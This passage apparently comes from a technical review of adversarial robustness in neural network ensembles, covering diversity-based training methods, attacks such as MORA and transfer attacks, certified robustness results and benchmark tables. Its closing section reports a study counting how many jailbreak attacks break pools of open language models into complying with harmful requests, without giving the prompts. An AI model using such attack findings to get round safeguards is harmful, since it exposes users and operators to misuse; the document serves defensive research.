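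The proof counts cases. Let r be the chance that a network gets the first input right, and also the chance that it gets the second right. One network's expected error on the pair is 1 − r. Two networks get the same input right with probability 2r², for an error of one half, and different inputs right with probability 2r², for an error of 0. If every other case counts as a complete failure, the ensemble's expected error is at most 1 − 3r². This is below 1 − r whenever r is above 1/3, which corresponds to the condition that Deng and Mu state as p ≥ 42.5%, with r = p − p²/2. At r = 0.45, the error falls from 0.55 to at most about 0.39.

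The figure of 2r² for different choices comes from multiplying the two networks' probabilities, which assumes they choose independently. If they always chose the same input, the ensemble would do no better than one network. The theorem therefore assumes the diversity that the training is supposed to create. It also applies only to fixed pairs of inputs, with no attacker searching for a perturbation. Deng and Mu acknowledge that it covers only two simple feed-forward networks.

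Real members only partly meet its conditions. Members of the ADP ensemble with iGAT classified 46.0% of attacked images correctly, but in 43.6% of those correct cases they gave the true class a probability below 0.5.

### Weighting the images on which other members disagree

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training, from *Learning from Peers*, also attacks the average prediction, but trains every member on the results. In a three-member ensemble, if the second and third members disagree about an image, the first has the casting vote. The method therefore gives such images more weight in the first member's training. For an image x and its attacked version x̃, it adds a term proportional to

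exp(μ · |F^2_y(x̃) − F^3_y(x̃)|) · ‖F^1(x̃) − F^1(x)‖².

The second factor penalises the first member for changing its prediction under attack. The first factor is 1 when the other two members agree and can reach 148 at μ = 5. A similar term for clean images protects ordinary accuracy.

Three ResNet-20 members reached 51.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on CIFAR-100. The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the parts:

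| Loss | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the ensemble | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| Plus penalty for changed predictions | 83.1% | 59.7% |
| Plus the same penalty, weighted by disagreement | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| Plus both penalties, unweighted | 85.3% | 58.4% |
| Full method | 85.7% | 59.3% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for 56.4 of the 59.3 points. The unweighted penalty adds 2 to 3 more. It can be used without an ensemble, since TRADES, a common method for single networks, also penalises a change in prediction under attack. Weighting by disagreement, the only part that depends on how members differ, adds 0.7 to 0.8 points. This gain may not hold under stronger attacks, because raising μ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

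## Applying the determinant to attacked inputs

ADP rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong classes on clean images. Guo and colleagues applied the same two terms, ensemble entropy and a log-determinant, to attacked images instead. Their method, AdvEOAP, kept 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, more than any other ensemble they tested. But in a separate test with a weaker attack, removing both diversity terms lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

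### Why exact diversity under attack is hard to compute

For regression on clean inputs, an ensemble's diversity is its members' average squared error minus the error of their mean. Guo and colleagues take the same difference under attack, with the worst perturbation chosen separately for each member and for the ensemble:

diversity = (1/K) Σ_k max_δ (f_k(x + δ) − y)² − max_δ (f̄(x + δ) − y)².

Here f_k is the single number that member k outputs, f̄ is the members' mean and δ stays within the budget ε. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for two ReLU networks. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. With an ℓ∞ budget of at most 1, the construction is:

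1. Build a network g with one input per variable, all starting at 0. Moving an input to +ε stands for "true" and moving it to −ε stands for "false".
2. For each clause, take the maximum of its inputs, flipping the sign of any negated variable. ReLU units can do this, because max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0).
3. Let g output the minimum over all clauses. It can reach ε only if some assignment satisfies them all.
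4. Add one more input, x₀, and define the members as f₁ = min(g, x₀) and f₂ = min(g, −x₀), with a target of −1.

The x₀ and −x₀ terms cancel in the mean of f₁ and f₂, so the mean never exceeds 0 and the ensemble's worst squared error is always 1. If the clauses can be satisfied, each member can reach ε by itself, which gives an error of (1 + ε)² and a diversity of 2ε + ε². If they can't be satisfied, g never rises above 0 and the diversity is 0. Even deciding whether the diversity is zero is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

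This is a worst-case result about specially built networks. The same paper proves that finding the largest squared error of a single ReLU network under attack is also NP-hard, so the difficulty lies in finding the worst perturbation rather than in comparing members. PGD can still estimate both maxima. But if PGD converges worse on the ensemble than on its members, the estimate of diversity will be too high because it will include the effect of gradient masking.

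### The first-order decomposition

To get a formula they could use, Guo and colleagues treated each member as linear near x. The worst error of a linear function within the budget is |f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f(x)‖_q, where ∇f is the gradient of the output. The norm is ℓ1 (q = 1) for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 (q = 2) for an ℓ2 attack. Squaring this for the members and for the ensemble, then subtracting, gives

ensemble loss = average member loss − P − G − C,

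where both losses are under attack and the three diversity terms are:

- **Prediction diversity:** P = (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − f̄)²
- **Gradient diversity:** G = (ε²/K) Σ_k (‖∇f_k‖_q² − ‖∇f̄‖_q²)
- **Cross diversity:** C = (2ε/K) Σ_k (|f_k − y| · ‖∇f_k‖_q − |f̄ − y| · ‖∇f̄‖_q)

P is the ordinary spread of the outputs and doesn't depend on ε. C grows with ε and G with ε², so the gradients matter more as the budget increases.

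Unlike P and G, C can be negative, so it may cancel the other two. Suppose the input is one number and ε is 1. One member is correct at x but has a slope of 2, while the other is off by 2 and has a slope of 0. P and G are both 1, and C is −2. An attacker can push either member, or their mean, to an error of 2, so averaging gives no protection.

For an ℓ2 attack, G is ε² times the variance of the members' gradients. G rises as the cosine between gradients falls, which supports the reasoning behind GAL. But it also rises as the gradients get longer. Longer gradients make each member easier to attack, so a larger G helps only if the average member loss doesn't rise with it.

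The version for cross-entropy covers two classes and has two diversity terms:

ensemble loss = average member loss − ε(1 − p̄_y) · [(1/K) Σ_k ‖∇f_k‖_q − ‖∇f̄‖_q] − (1/K) Σ_k KL(p̄, p_k).

Here f_k is a logit, p̄ is the ensemble's prediction on its own worst input, and p_k is member k's prediction on that member's worst input. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Neither term can be negative. The formula assumes the ensemble averages logits, whereas ADP averages probabilities.

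### Two ensembles with the same gradient cosine

Guo and colleagues give an example to show that the cosine between gradients does not determine robustness. The input has two values and sits at (1, 0), the target is 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 2. One ensemble consists of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂. The other consists of, approximately, 1.23x₁ + 1.99x₂ and 1.23x₁ − 1.99x₂. The cosine is −0.447 in both. Working out the terms gives:

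| Ensemble | Average member loss | P | G | C | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Second | 24 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

The second ensemble has slightly less gradient diversity but a lower loss, because its cross diversity is positive. It also does worse without an attack, since both its members output 1.23 instead of 1.

Their experimental evidence against the cosine is weaker. They trained up to 12 small convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 and found that the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling as they added members, while the average cosine hardly changed. But adding members raises G even at a fixed cosine. If all gradients have the same length and every pair has cosine c, G under an ℓ2 attack is proportional to (1 − c)(K − 1)/K, which grows by 83% from two members to 12. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cosine is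 a poor guide when comparing ensembles of the same size.

### AdvEOAP step by step

The cross-entropy formula compares predictions on attacked inputs, so Guo and colleagues chose to diversify those. AdvEOAP stands for adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions. For each batch it does the following:

1. Attack each member separately with ten PGD steps, turning the image x into x_1 for member 1, x_2 for member 2 and so on.
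2. Compute each member's cross-entropy on its own attacked image.
3. Average the members' predictions F^k(x_k) and take the entropy of the result.
4. Remove the true class from each F^k(x_k), normalise what remains, and take the log-determinant of the resulting Gram matrix.
5. Update the members to lower the cross-entropy and raise λ · (entropy + α · log-determinant), with λ = 10 and α = 0.02.

Attacking every member makes training take about K times as much computation as adversarially training one network. The diversity terms add little time, raising each pass through CIFAR-10 from 123.8 to 125.5 seconds.

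The loss weights entropy 50 times as heavily as the log-determinant, compared with four times in ADP. If it sums the members' cross-entropies, as ADP's does, the optimal true-class probability is only about 0.42 for eight members and ten classes, according to the equation from Pang and colleagues.

An orthogonality theorem describes the ideal outcome, assuming that the attack always leaves each member with a cross-entropy of at least B, so that no member can give the true class a probability above e^(−B). At the optimum, every member gives the true class exactly that probability and spreads the rest evenly over its own set of wrong classes. The proof does not account for the case where the entropy term favours a true-class probability below e^(−B), and members would then settle at that lower value. The theorem also requires the number of members, K, to divide the number of wrong classes,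 L − 1. With nine wrong classes in each dataset, this holds for the three-member ensembles Guo and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not for their eight-member ensemble on CIFAR-10.

### The effect of ℓ1 normalisation

ADP divides each member's wrong-class predictions by their ℓ2 length. The AdvEOAP paper describes ℓ1 normalisation, which divides them by their sum. This changes what the determinant rewards. Write u^k for member k's wrong-class shares, which add up to 1, and G for ADP's Gram matrix of cosines. The log-determinant under ℓ1 is

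log det G + Σ_k log ‖u^k‖₂².

The extra term rewards each member for concentrating its wrong-class probability, because the squared length of u^k is 1 if all of that probability is on one class and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n classes. Suppose three members divide nine wrong classes between them, and each spreads its probability evenly over its own three. The determinant is then 1 under ℓ2 but only 1/27 under ℓ1. It reaches 1 under ℓ1 only if each member puts all its wrong-class probability on a single class.

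The theorem requires the determinant and the entropy to reach their maxima together. They do under ℓ2, but under ℓ1 they conflict unless the number of members equals the number of wrong classes. At α = 0.02 the conflict is mild. If the true class has a probability of 0.4, moving from the even split to one class per member adds 0.066 to the determinant term but loses 0.66 in entropy, so the even split still scores higher. With eight members and nine wrong classes, most members have only one class each anyway. The ℓ1 description may also be a mistake, and the experiments may have used ℓ2.

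### How an ensemble can be right when every member is wrong

The appeal of orthogonal predictions under attack is clearest in the earlier example of three members and four classes. Suppose the attacks have had this effect:

| | True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Wrong class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 on x_1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 on x_2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
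| Member 3 on x_3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging logits instead of probabilities would raise the true class's probability from 0.40 to 0.55 and lower each wrong class's from 0.20 to 0.15. The determinant is 0.89 with ℓ2 normalisation and 0.32 with ℓ1. It would be 0 in both cases if all three members had assigned their 0.5 to class A.

However, the three rows come from three different images, whereas the members of an ensemble all receive the same image, so the average in the last row is not the ensemble's prediction on any input. If PGD has found each member's worst case, every member gives the true class at least 0.4 on every image within the budget, but the remaining probability, up to 0.6, can go to any other class. There could be a single image x′ on which all three members give 0.41 to the true class and 0.59 to class A. The ensemble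 would be wrong on x′, but AdvEOAP would not penalise this, because x′ is not the worst image for any one member. Computing the determinant on images attacked against the whole ensemble would measure the members' diversity on the kind of input that an attacker of the ensemble would use.

Members trained to favour different wrong classes may still do so on other attacked images, because the same weights process them all. Guo and colleagues found that, under attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, eight members chose more distinct wrong classes when trained with the diversity terms than without them.

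### Results under AutoAttack

The main experiments used ResNet-20 members, three each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | 94.1% | 80.5% | 47.9% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 92.9% | 77.7% | 42.2% |
| TRS | 78.6% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| iGAT, applied to ADP | 48.6% | 48.8% | 12.1% |
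| DVERGE | 0.0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| PDD | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Guo and colleagues also looked for gradient masking. They scaled up the logits, left out one ensemble member, attacked a random half of the members at each step, ran the gradient-free Square Attack, and averaged gradients over random rotations. Across these five tests on CIFAR-10, AdvEOAP's lead over adversarially trained ADP ranged from 0 to 6.2 points. Its lowest score was 42.0%, below its AutoAttack result, but that score may come from the rotation test, which may have rotated the images themselves.

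The paper doesn't report clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so we don't know how much accuracy on ordinary images is lost in gaining this robustness. All three datasets have ten classes, so the experiments don't test the difficulties that arise with more classes.

### How much adversarial training contributes

The ablation used APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

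| Training | Accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|
| ADP | 0.0% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 44.2% |
| AdvEOAP without its diversity terms | 50.8% |
| AdvEOAP | 52.0% |

Without its diversity terms, AdvEOAP only adversarially trains each member on attacks against itself. This training alone reached 50.8% accuracy, 98% of the full method's. The diversity terms added 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on MNIST and 1.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

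The ablation also weakens Guo and colleagues' explanation for why AdvEOAP beats adversarially trained ADP, which is that ADP measures diversity on clean inputs. AdvEOAP leads by 7.8 points, and still leads by 6.6 without any diversity terms. Either ADP's clean-input terms do harm during adversarial training, or the two methods were adversarially trained in different ways. Bui and colleagues found that training each member on attacks against it gave four to six points more under AutoAttack than training the ensemble as one model, so such a difference could explain most of the gap. A direct test would keep the adversarial training fixed and compute the diversity terms on clean images, on attacked images or not at all.

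Even the 1.2 points can't be credited to the determinant, because the ablation also removed the entropy term. The entropy term has by far the larger weight here, and it produced most of ADP's apparent gains in 2019.

The gain may not hold under stronger attacks either. AdvEOAP lost 4.1 points when the attack changed from APGD to AutoAttack, while adversarially trained ADP lost only 2.0. If AdvEOAP without its diversity terms also lost 2.0 points, it would score 48.8% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the full method's 47.9%. MORA, an attack designed for ensembles that adjusts the weight on each member, causes a similar drop by itself, lowering AdvEOAP to 48.3%.

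Guo and colleagues averaged the CIFAR-10 gain over 50 runs and report a standard deviation of 0.26 points. They say the runs had different random initialisations. If that refers to the starting points of the attacks rather than to newly trained networks, the gain would vary more between ensembles than this standard deviation suggests.

### Scores for the same methods in other papers

Two other papers tested several of the same methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with very different results. Deng and Mu also used eight ResNet-20 members, and *Learning from Peers* used three. Both set ε at about 0.031, slightly above the 0.03 in the AdvEOAP experiments.

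| Method | Guo and colleagues | Deng and Mu | *Learning from Peers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 0.0% (42.2% with adversarial training) | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 0.0% | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| DVERGE | 1.7% | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| TRS | 32.6% | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| iGAT, applied to ADP | 12.1% | 40.4% | – |

Adversarial training probably explains the first three rows. Guo and colleagues say they trained ADP and GAL without it, and their DVERGE score is consistent with training on DVERGE's original loss alone. In the other two papers, clean accuracies of 80% to 85% suggest these ensembles were adversarially trained. The zeros for ADP and GAL therefore come from comparing a method that uses adversarial training with two that don't.

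The iGAT score is harder to explain. Deng and Mu measured 40.4% for iGAT with the same starting objective, architecture and number of members, at a slightly larger budget. Guo and colleagues say their iGAT baseline builds on adversarially trained ADP, but it scored 30 points below that ensemble despite being trained for almost twice as long. The gap seems more likely to come from a problem in the reproduction than from a weakness in iGAT.

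TRS's score varies from 9.1% to 39.1%, so it must depend heavily on details of training. In *Learning from Peers*, the members of ADP, GAL and TRS ensembles share one Adam optimiser, while those of DVERGE and the paper's own method each have a separate optimiser of another type. Adding the paper's penalties on changed and inaccurate predictions to the adversarial training raised ADP from 36.1% to 43.0%, GAL from 34.7% to 44.2% and TRS from 39.1% to 45.7%. These gains are several times larger than the 1.2 points from AdvEOAP's diversity terms.

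### Comparison with single robust models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger attack that someone has reported. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, slightly harder than the 0.03 used for AdvEOAP. Their 2026 table of downloadable models includes:

| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (highest robust accuracy) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
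| PreActResNet-18, trained with generated images | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained with stronger data augmentation | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks | 86.0% | 51.6% |

AdvEOAP is 26 points below the best single network and 4.6 below the ResNet-18. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 53.4% for 98 models on the full leaderboard, also above AdvEOAP. The leading models rank highest because of adversarial training at a much larger scale. None of the models in the RobustBench table was trained with ADP, GAL, TRS, DVERGE or AdvEOAP, but this may only be because nobody submitted one.

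The table does include combinations of networks that differ by design. MixedNUTS joins an ordinary classifier to an adversarially trained one and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. The ordinary classifier serves to recover clean accuracy rather than to resist attacks that fool the other network. Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. According to Bunzel, even the ten most robust models on the leaderboard average 5.9 points less than the best ordinary classifier.

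Size accounts for some of AdvEOAP's deficit. Its eight ResNet-20 networks have about 2 million parameters in total, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18, and larger networks generally gain more from adversarial training. Guo and colleagues did not include the most useful comparison, a single adversarially trained network of about 2 million parameters, which would show whether dividing that capacity among eight members helps.

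## Whether low transfer makes the whole ensemble robust

Low transfer between members does not make an ensemble robust to white-box attackers, because they can attack the members' average directly, while a transfer table only records attacks on one member at a time. In a simple linear model with no transfer, an ensemble of K equally fragile members withstands ℓ2 perturbations only √K times as large as each member does, and it may gain nothing under an ℓ∞ budget. Low transfer helps more against attackers who have to work from other models.

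### A linear ensemble with no transfer

Suppose there are two classes, and let member k's margin be its score for the true class minus its score for the other, so the member is right when its margin is positive. Suppose also that every member has the same margin m at x, and that the margins are linear in the input, with orthogonal gradients g_1 to g_K of equal ℓ2 length g. The ensemble's margin is the average of its members' margins.

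The smallest perturbation that fools member 1 moves the input a distance m/g against g_1. The other members' gradients are orthogonal to g_1, so their margins don't change, and every off-diagonal entry in the transfer table is 0%.

To fool the ensemble, the attacker moves against the average gradient instead. The squared lengths of orthogonal vectors add up, so the average gradient has length g/√K, and the attacker has to move √K · m/g. That is 1.7 times as far as for a single member when K = 3, and three times as far when K = 9. At that distance all K margins reach zero, so a slightly longer perturbation fools every member, even though no attack on one member fooled any other.

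The gain shrinks if the gradients are not quite orthogonal. If every pair has cosine c, the factor is √(K/(1 + (K − 1)c)):

| Members | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

If c is positive, the factor never exceeds 1/√c, however many members the ensemble has. A negative c would help more. At c = −1/(K − 1), the average gradient is zero and no perturbation can fool the linear ensemble. But its output then doesn't depend on the image, so a useful classifier could behave this way only in a small region around each input.

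Under an ℓ∞ budget, the distance to an error is the margin divided by the ℓ1 size of the gradient (the sum of its absolute entries). Suppose each member relies on its own set of pixels and all the gradients have the same ℓ1 size. The gradients are orthogonal and transfer is zero, as before. But the average gradient has the same ℓ1 size as each member's, because nothing cancels, so the ensemble fails at the same ε as a single member. The budget lets the attacker change every pixel by ε, so the attacker can target all the members at once.

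Orthogonal gradients help under ℓ∞ if they cancel pixel by pixel. If three members' gradients have the same magnitude at every pixel but random signs, the average gradient has about half the ℓ1 norm of each member's, and the ensemble withstands about twice the ε. Gradient similarity is close to 0 in this case and exactly 0 in the previous case, so it can't distinguish an ensemble that doubles its members' robustness from one that adds none.

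### Fragile members

These factors are too small to make ordinary networks as robust as adversarially trained ones. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, attacks typically needed a perturbation 15 times as large to fool an adversarially trained network as to fool an ordinary one. Even if the √K rule held for ℓ∞ attacks, an ensemble of ordinary networks would need about 225 members with orthogonal gradients to close that gap.

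Averaging a robust member with a fragile one can also make the ensemble less robust than the robust member alone. Suppose two members both have a margin of 1, with orthogonal gradients of length 1 and 5. The first withstands an ℓ2 perturbation of 1 and the second only 0.2. Their average gradient has length 2.55, so the ensemble fails at 0.39. This is less than half the perturbation the first member withstands alone, even though no attack transfers between the two.

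Real networks are not linear, so an ensemble could in principle do better than this. The bounds in *TRS* don't show whether it can, because they cover transfer between members and not attacks on the average.

### Why an attack on the average can stall

Diverse ensembles are harder to evaluate than single networks, and part of their apparent robustness comes from attacks that get stuck. *MORA* (2022), which introduces a model-reweighing attack, gives two reasons. The ensembles obscure their gradients, and the members' gradients may counteract one another when the attacker simply adds them up.

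The second problem appears in a small example with three members and two classes, where the attacker moves a distance t along some direction. The margins are 1 − t for the first two members and 1 + 2t for the third, and a logistic function turns each margain into a probability. At t = 0, every member gives the true class a probability of 0.73. The three gradients sum to zero there, so an attack that starts at the original image has no direction to follow.

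With a random start, the result depends on which side of zero the attack begins:

- If t starts above zero, the attack keeps increasing it. At t = 3 the first two members are wrong, and the average for the true class is 0.41, so the ensemble is wrong too.
- If t starts below zero, the attack lowers it to −2 and stops. It has fooled only the third member, the average for the true class is 0.65, and a small step either way raises it.

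An attacker who gave the third member zero weight would always move in the successful direction. *MORA* applies this idea by adjusting the weight of each member's gradient during the search.

Saturation makes the problem worse when an ensemble averages probabilities. With two classes, member k's influence on the gradient is proportional to F^k_y(1 − F^k_y). A member that gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 therefore has about 1/2,500 of the influence of one that gives it 0.5, even if it is the member the attacker most needs to change.

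The attacker doesn't need to fool most of the members either, because a few badly fooled ones can outweigh the rest in the average.

*MORA* reports that earlier evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all the ensemble defences it examined, to varying degrees. Its attack reduced the robust accuracy of most of these defences to 0% or near it, at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The attack worked whether the ensemble averaged probabilities, averaged logits or took a vote, and it converged much faster than other white-box attacks. This fits the history of ADP, which Tramèr and his co-authors needed hundreds of steps and a second type of attack to break.

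Reweighting has less effect on ensembles whose members are individually robust. AdvEOAP, whose members are adversarially trained, was about as accurate under MORA as under AutoAttack.

### Conditions for certified robustness

A certificate avoids the question of whether an attack has converged, because it proves that no perturbation within a given distance changes the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derive such a guarantee for ensembles. For each wrong class j, take the average over members of the margin F^k_y − F^k_j at x, and call it M. Let D be the ℓ2 length of the average gradient of these margins, and let κ limit how fast the gradient of any class probability changes. The ensemble's answer is constant within ℓ2 distance r if, for every j,

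D ≤ M/r − κr.

It can be constant within r only if D ≤ M/r + κr. When κ is 0, the two conditions are the same, and the largest safe radius is M/D, as in the linear example.

Curvature reduces the gain the theorem guarantees. For a member with a margin of 0.6, a gradient of length 1 and κ = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.42. For three such members with orthogonal gradients, it is 0.54, which is 1.3 times as large, compared with 1.7 times without curvature.

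The theorem of Yang, Li and colleagues requires an ensemble's average gradient to be short relative to its average margin. K identical copies of one robust network can meet that requirement, so the theorem does not show that diversity is necessary, although they conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness.

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) works with a similar quantity. It bounds each member's margin by a linear function. Noise in these functions may cancel when the ensemble combines them, but equal weights can't guarantee this with only a few members, so the paper's method, RobBoost, chooses the weights that maximise the certified margins.

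### Certified accuracy with diverse gradients

Ordinary networks have such a large κ that the theorem certifies almost nothing. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore use randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p, it can't change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

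Diversity-regularised training (DRT) adds two terms for each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly. One penalises the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients, and the other rewards large margins. The first term falls if the gradients diverge or get shorter, so it combines two aims for which TRS uses separate terms.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 members, it was:

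| Model | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained with noise | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Average of three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Average of three, with DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, with adversarial training | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
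| Average of three, with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

The gains are well below the factor of √K in the linear example. If three adversarially trained members extended every radius by √3, or about 1.7, the ensemble would have about 40% certified accuracy at r = 1.5, since one network has roughly that at 0.87. Plain averaging gave 24.2% and DRT 30.3%. Interpolation between the radii in the table's source suggests that the ensembles reach these accuracies at radii about 1.06 and 1.27 times as large as the single network does.

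DRT did 6 to 10 points better at large radii than the versions of ADP and GAL that Yang, Li and colleagues adapted for certification. In their ablation, both DRT terms helped, and the gradient term mattered more at large radii. But that term also makes gradients smaller, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from diversity.

DRT has also been tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and has rarely been used to test diversity objectives. With adversarially trained members, DRT lowered accuracy on clean images (r = 0) from 55.2% to 49.8% and raised accuracy at a large radius (r = 3) from 22.0% to 23.2%.

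An ensemble can also enlarge certified radii without low transfer. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) explains that averaging makes predictions vary less under noise, which raises the probability of the most common answer. At σ = 0.5, raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.82. The radius can grow even if the members all fail under the same worst-case perturbation, because random noise rarely points in that direction.

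### Members trained with different amounts of noise

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, try to reduce transfer by varying the noise. Each of five members trains with its own noise level, drawn from between half and one and a half times a base value. The members learn from another network's softened predictions, at a different temperature each, and the ensemble gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. SWEEN, the rival ensemble in the table, is an earlier method that also smooths a weighted average:

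| Dataset | σ | Radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR without varied noise | CEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.125 | 0.3 | 13% | 18% | 24% | 26% |

The gain from varying the noise was between 1 and 5 points. On TinyImageNet, most of the improvement over SWEEN came from the other parts of the method.

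Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with DRT. The best CEAR variant certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 39.5% for DRT with adversarial training. CEAR's single-network baseline was also weaker, at 15% compared with 23.1% for DRT's. CEAR gained 10 points over its baseline at this radius, and DRT without adversarial training gained 11 over its own.

Attacks on one member at a time fooled the SWEEN ensemble 60% of the time and the CEAR ensemble 46% of the time on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. These figures are less reliable than the certificates because CEAR adds noise to its inputs at test time to obscure gradients, which may weaken the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

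### How the attack affects measured transfer

A low transfer rate can also be an artefact of the attack. Wang and colleagues' benchmark tested adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 against PiT, a vision transformer, and DiffPure, a defence that cleans images before classifying them. Which target looked safer depended on the attack. One attack, which spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels, fooled PiT on 16.9% of images and DiffPure on 38.3%. Another, which adjusts each gradient using the average gradient nearby, fooled PiT on 47.0% and DiffPure on 22.9%.

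Settings that strengthen attacks from one kind of network may weaken them from another. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, studied input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of an attack. Most recent transfer attacks include it by default. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, the average success rate against four other networks was:

| Network used to make the examples | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
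|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Input diversity reduced the gap between the two sources from 32 points to 7. The likely reason, which Jiang and Chen offer tentatively, is that resizing averages out noise in the gradient but also shifts the gradient away from the one the attacker wants. An ordinary network's gradients are noisy enough that the averaging helps more than the shift hurts, but an adversarially trained network's gradients have little noise to remove, so resizing mostly just shifts them.

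The effect of input diversity on transfer varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, it lowered transfer from two robust networks by 7 to 8 points and raised it from an ordinary one by at most 4. On CIFAR-100, it changed transfer by no more than 1.5 points, and not in the expected directions. The experiments covered only networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and none of the sources was an ensemble.

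Adversarially trained members may look more diverse than they are if the researcher leaves input diversity on. A fairer transfer table would use several attacks and report the highest transfer rate for each pair of members.

### Attackers without the model's parameters

Low transfer helps when the attacker can't compute the target's gradients. DVERGE's black-box results showed this, although the protection was much weaker when the attacker used other DVERGE ensembles.

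Such attackers can also look for weaknesses that many models share. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack on several substitute models together. The attack favours perturbations that are close to each model's optimum and in a region where the loss is flat, and the paper finds that both properties are associated with higher transfer. Testing a defence only against examples made on one substitute leaves out this kind of attack.

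Low transfer also matters when models run separately rather than being averaged, because an attacker who wants to break all of them may need many different inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They find the smallest number of altered inputs that between them fool every model in a pool, or a chosen share of the models, and divide it by the number of models.

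In the linear example, fooling n members with orthogonal gradients at once takes a perturbation √n times as large as fooling one. To fool each of nine members at least once, an attacker needs nine inputs if the budget is just enough for one member, three if it is twice that, and one if it is three times that. A transfer table would be the same at all three budgets, because attacks on single members show zero transfer.

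Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared pools of classifiers on MNIST. Pools whose classifiers had different architectures and training methods took more distinct inputs to break than pools whose classifiers differed only in their random initial weights, and the advantage persisted as the budget grew.

They then tested open language models, counting a model as broken if it complied with a harmful request. The pools were trained first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed to break every model fell at each stage:

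| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from one developer | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

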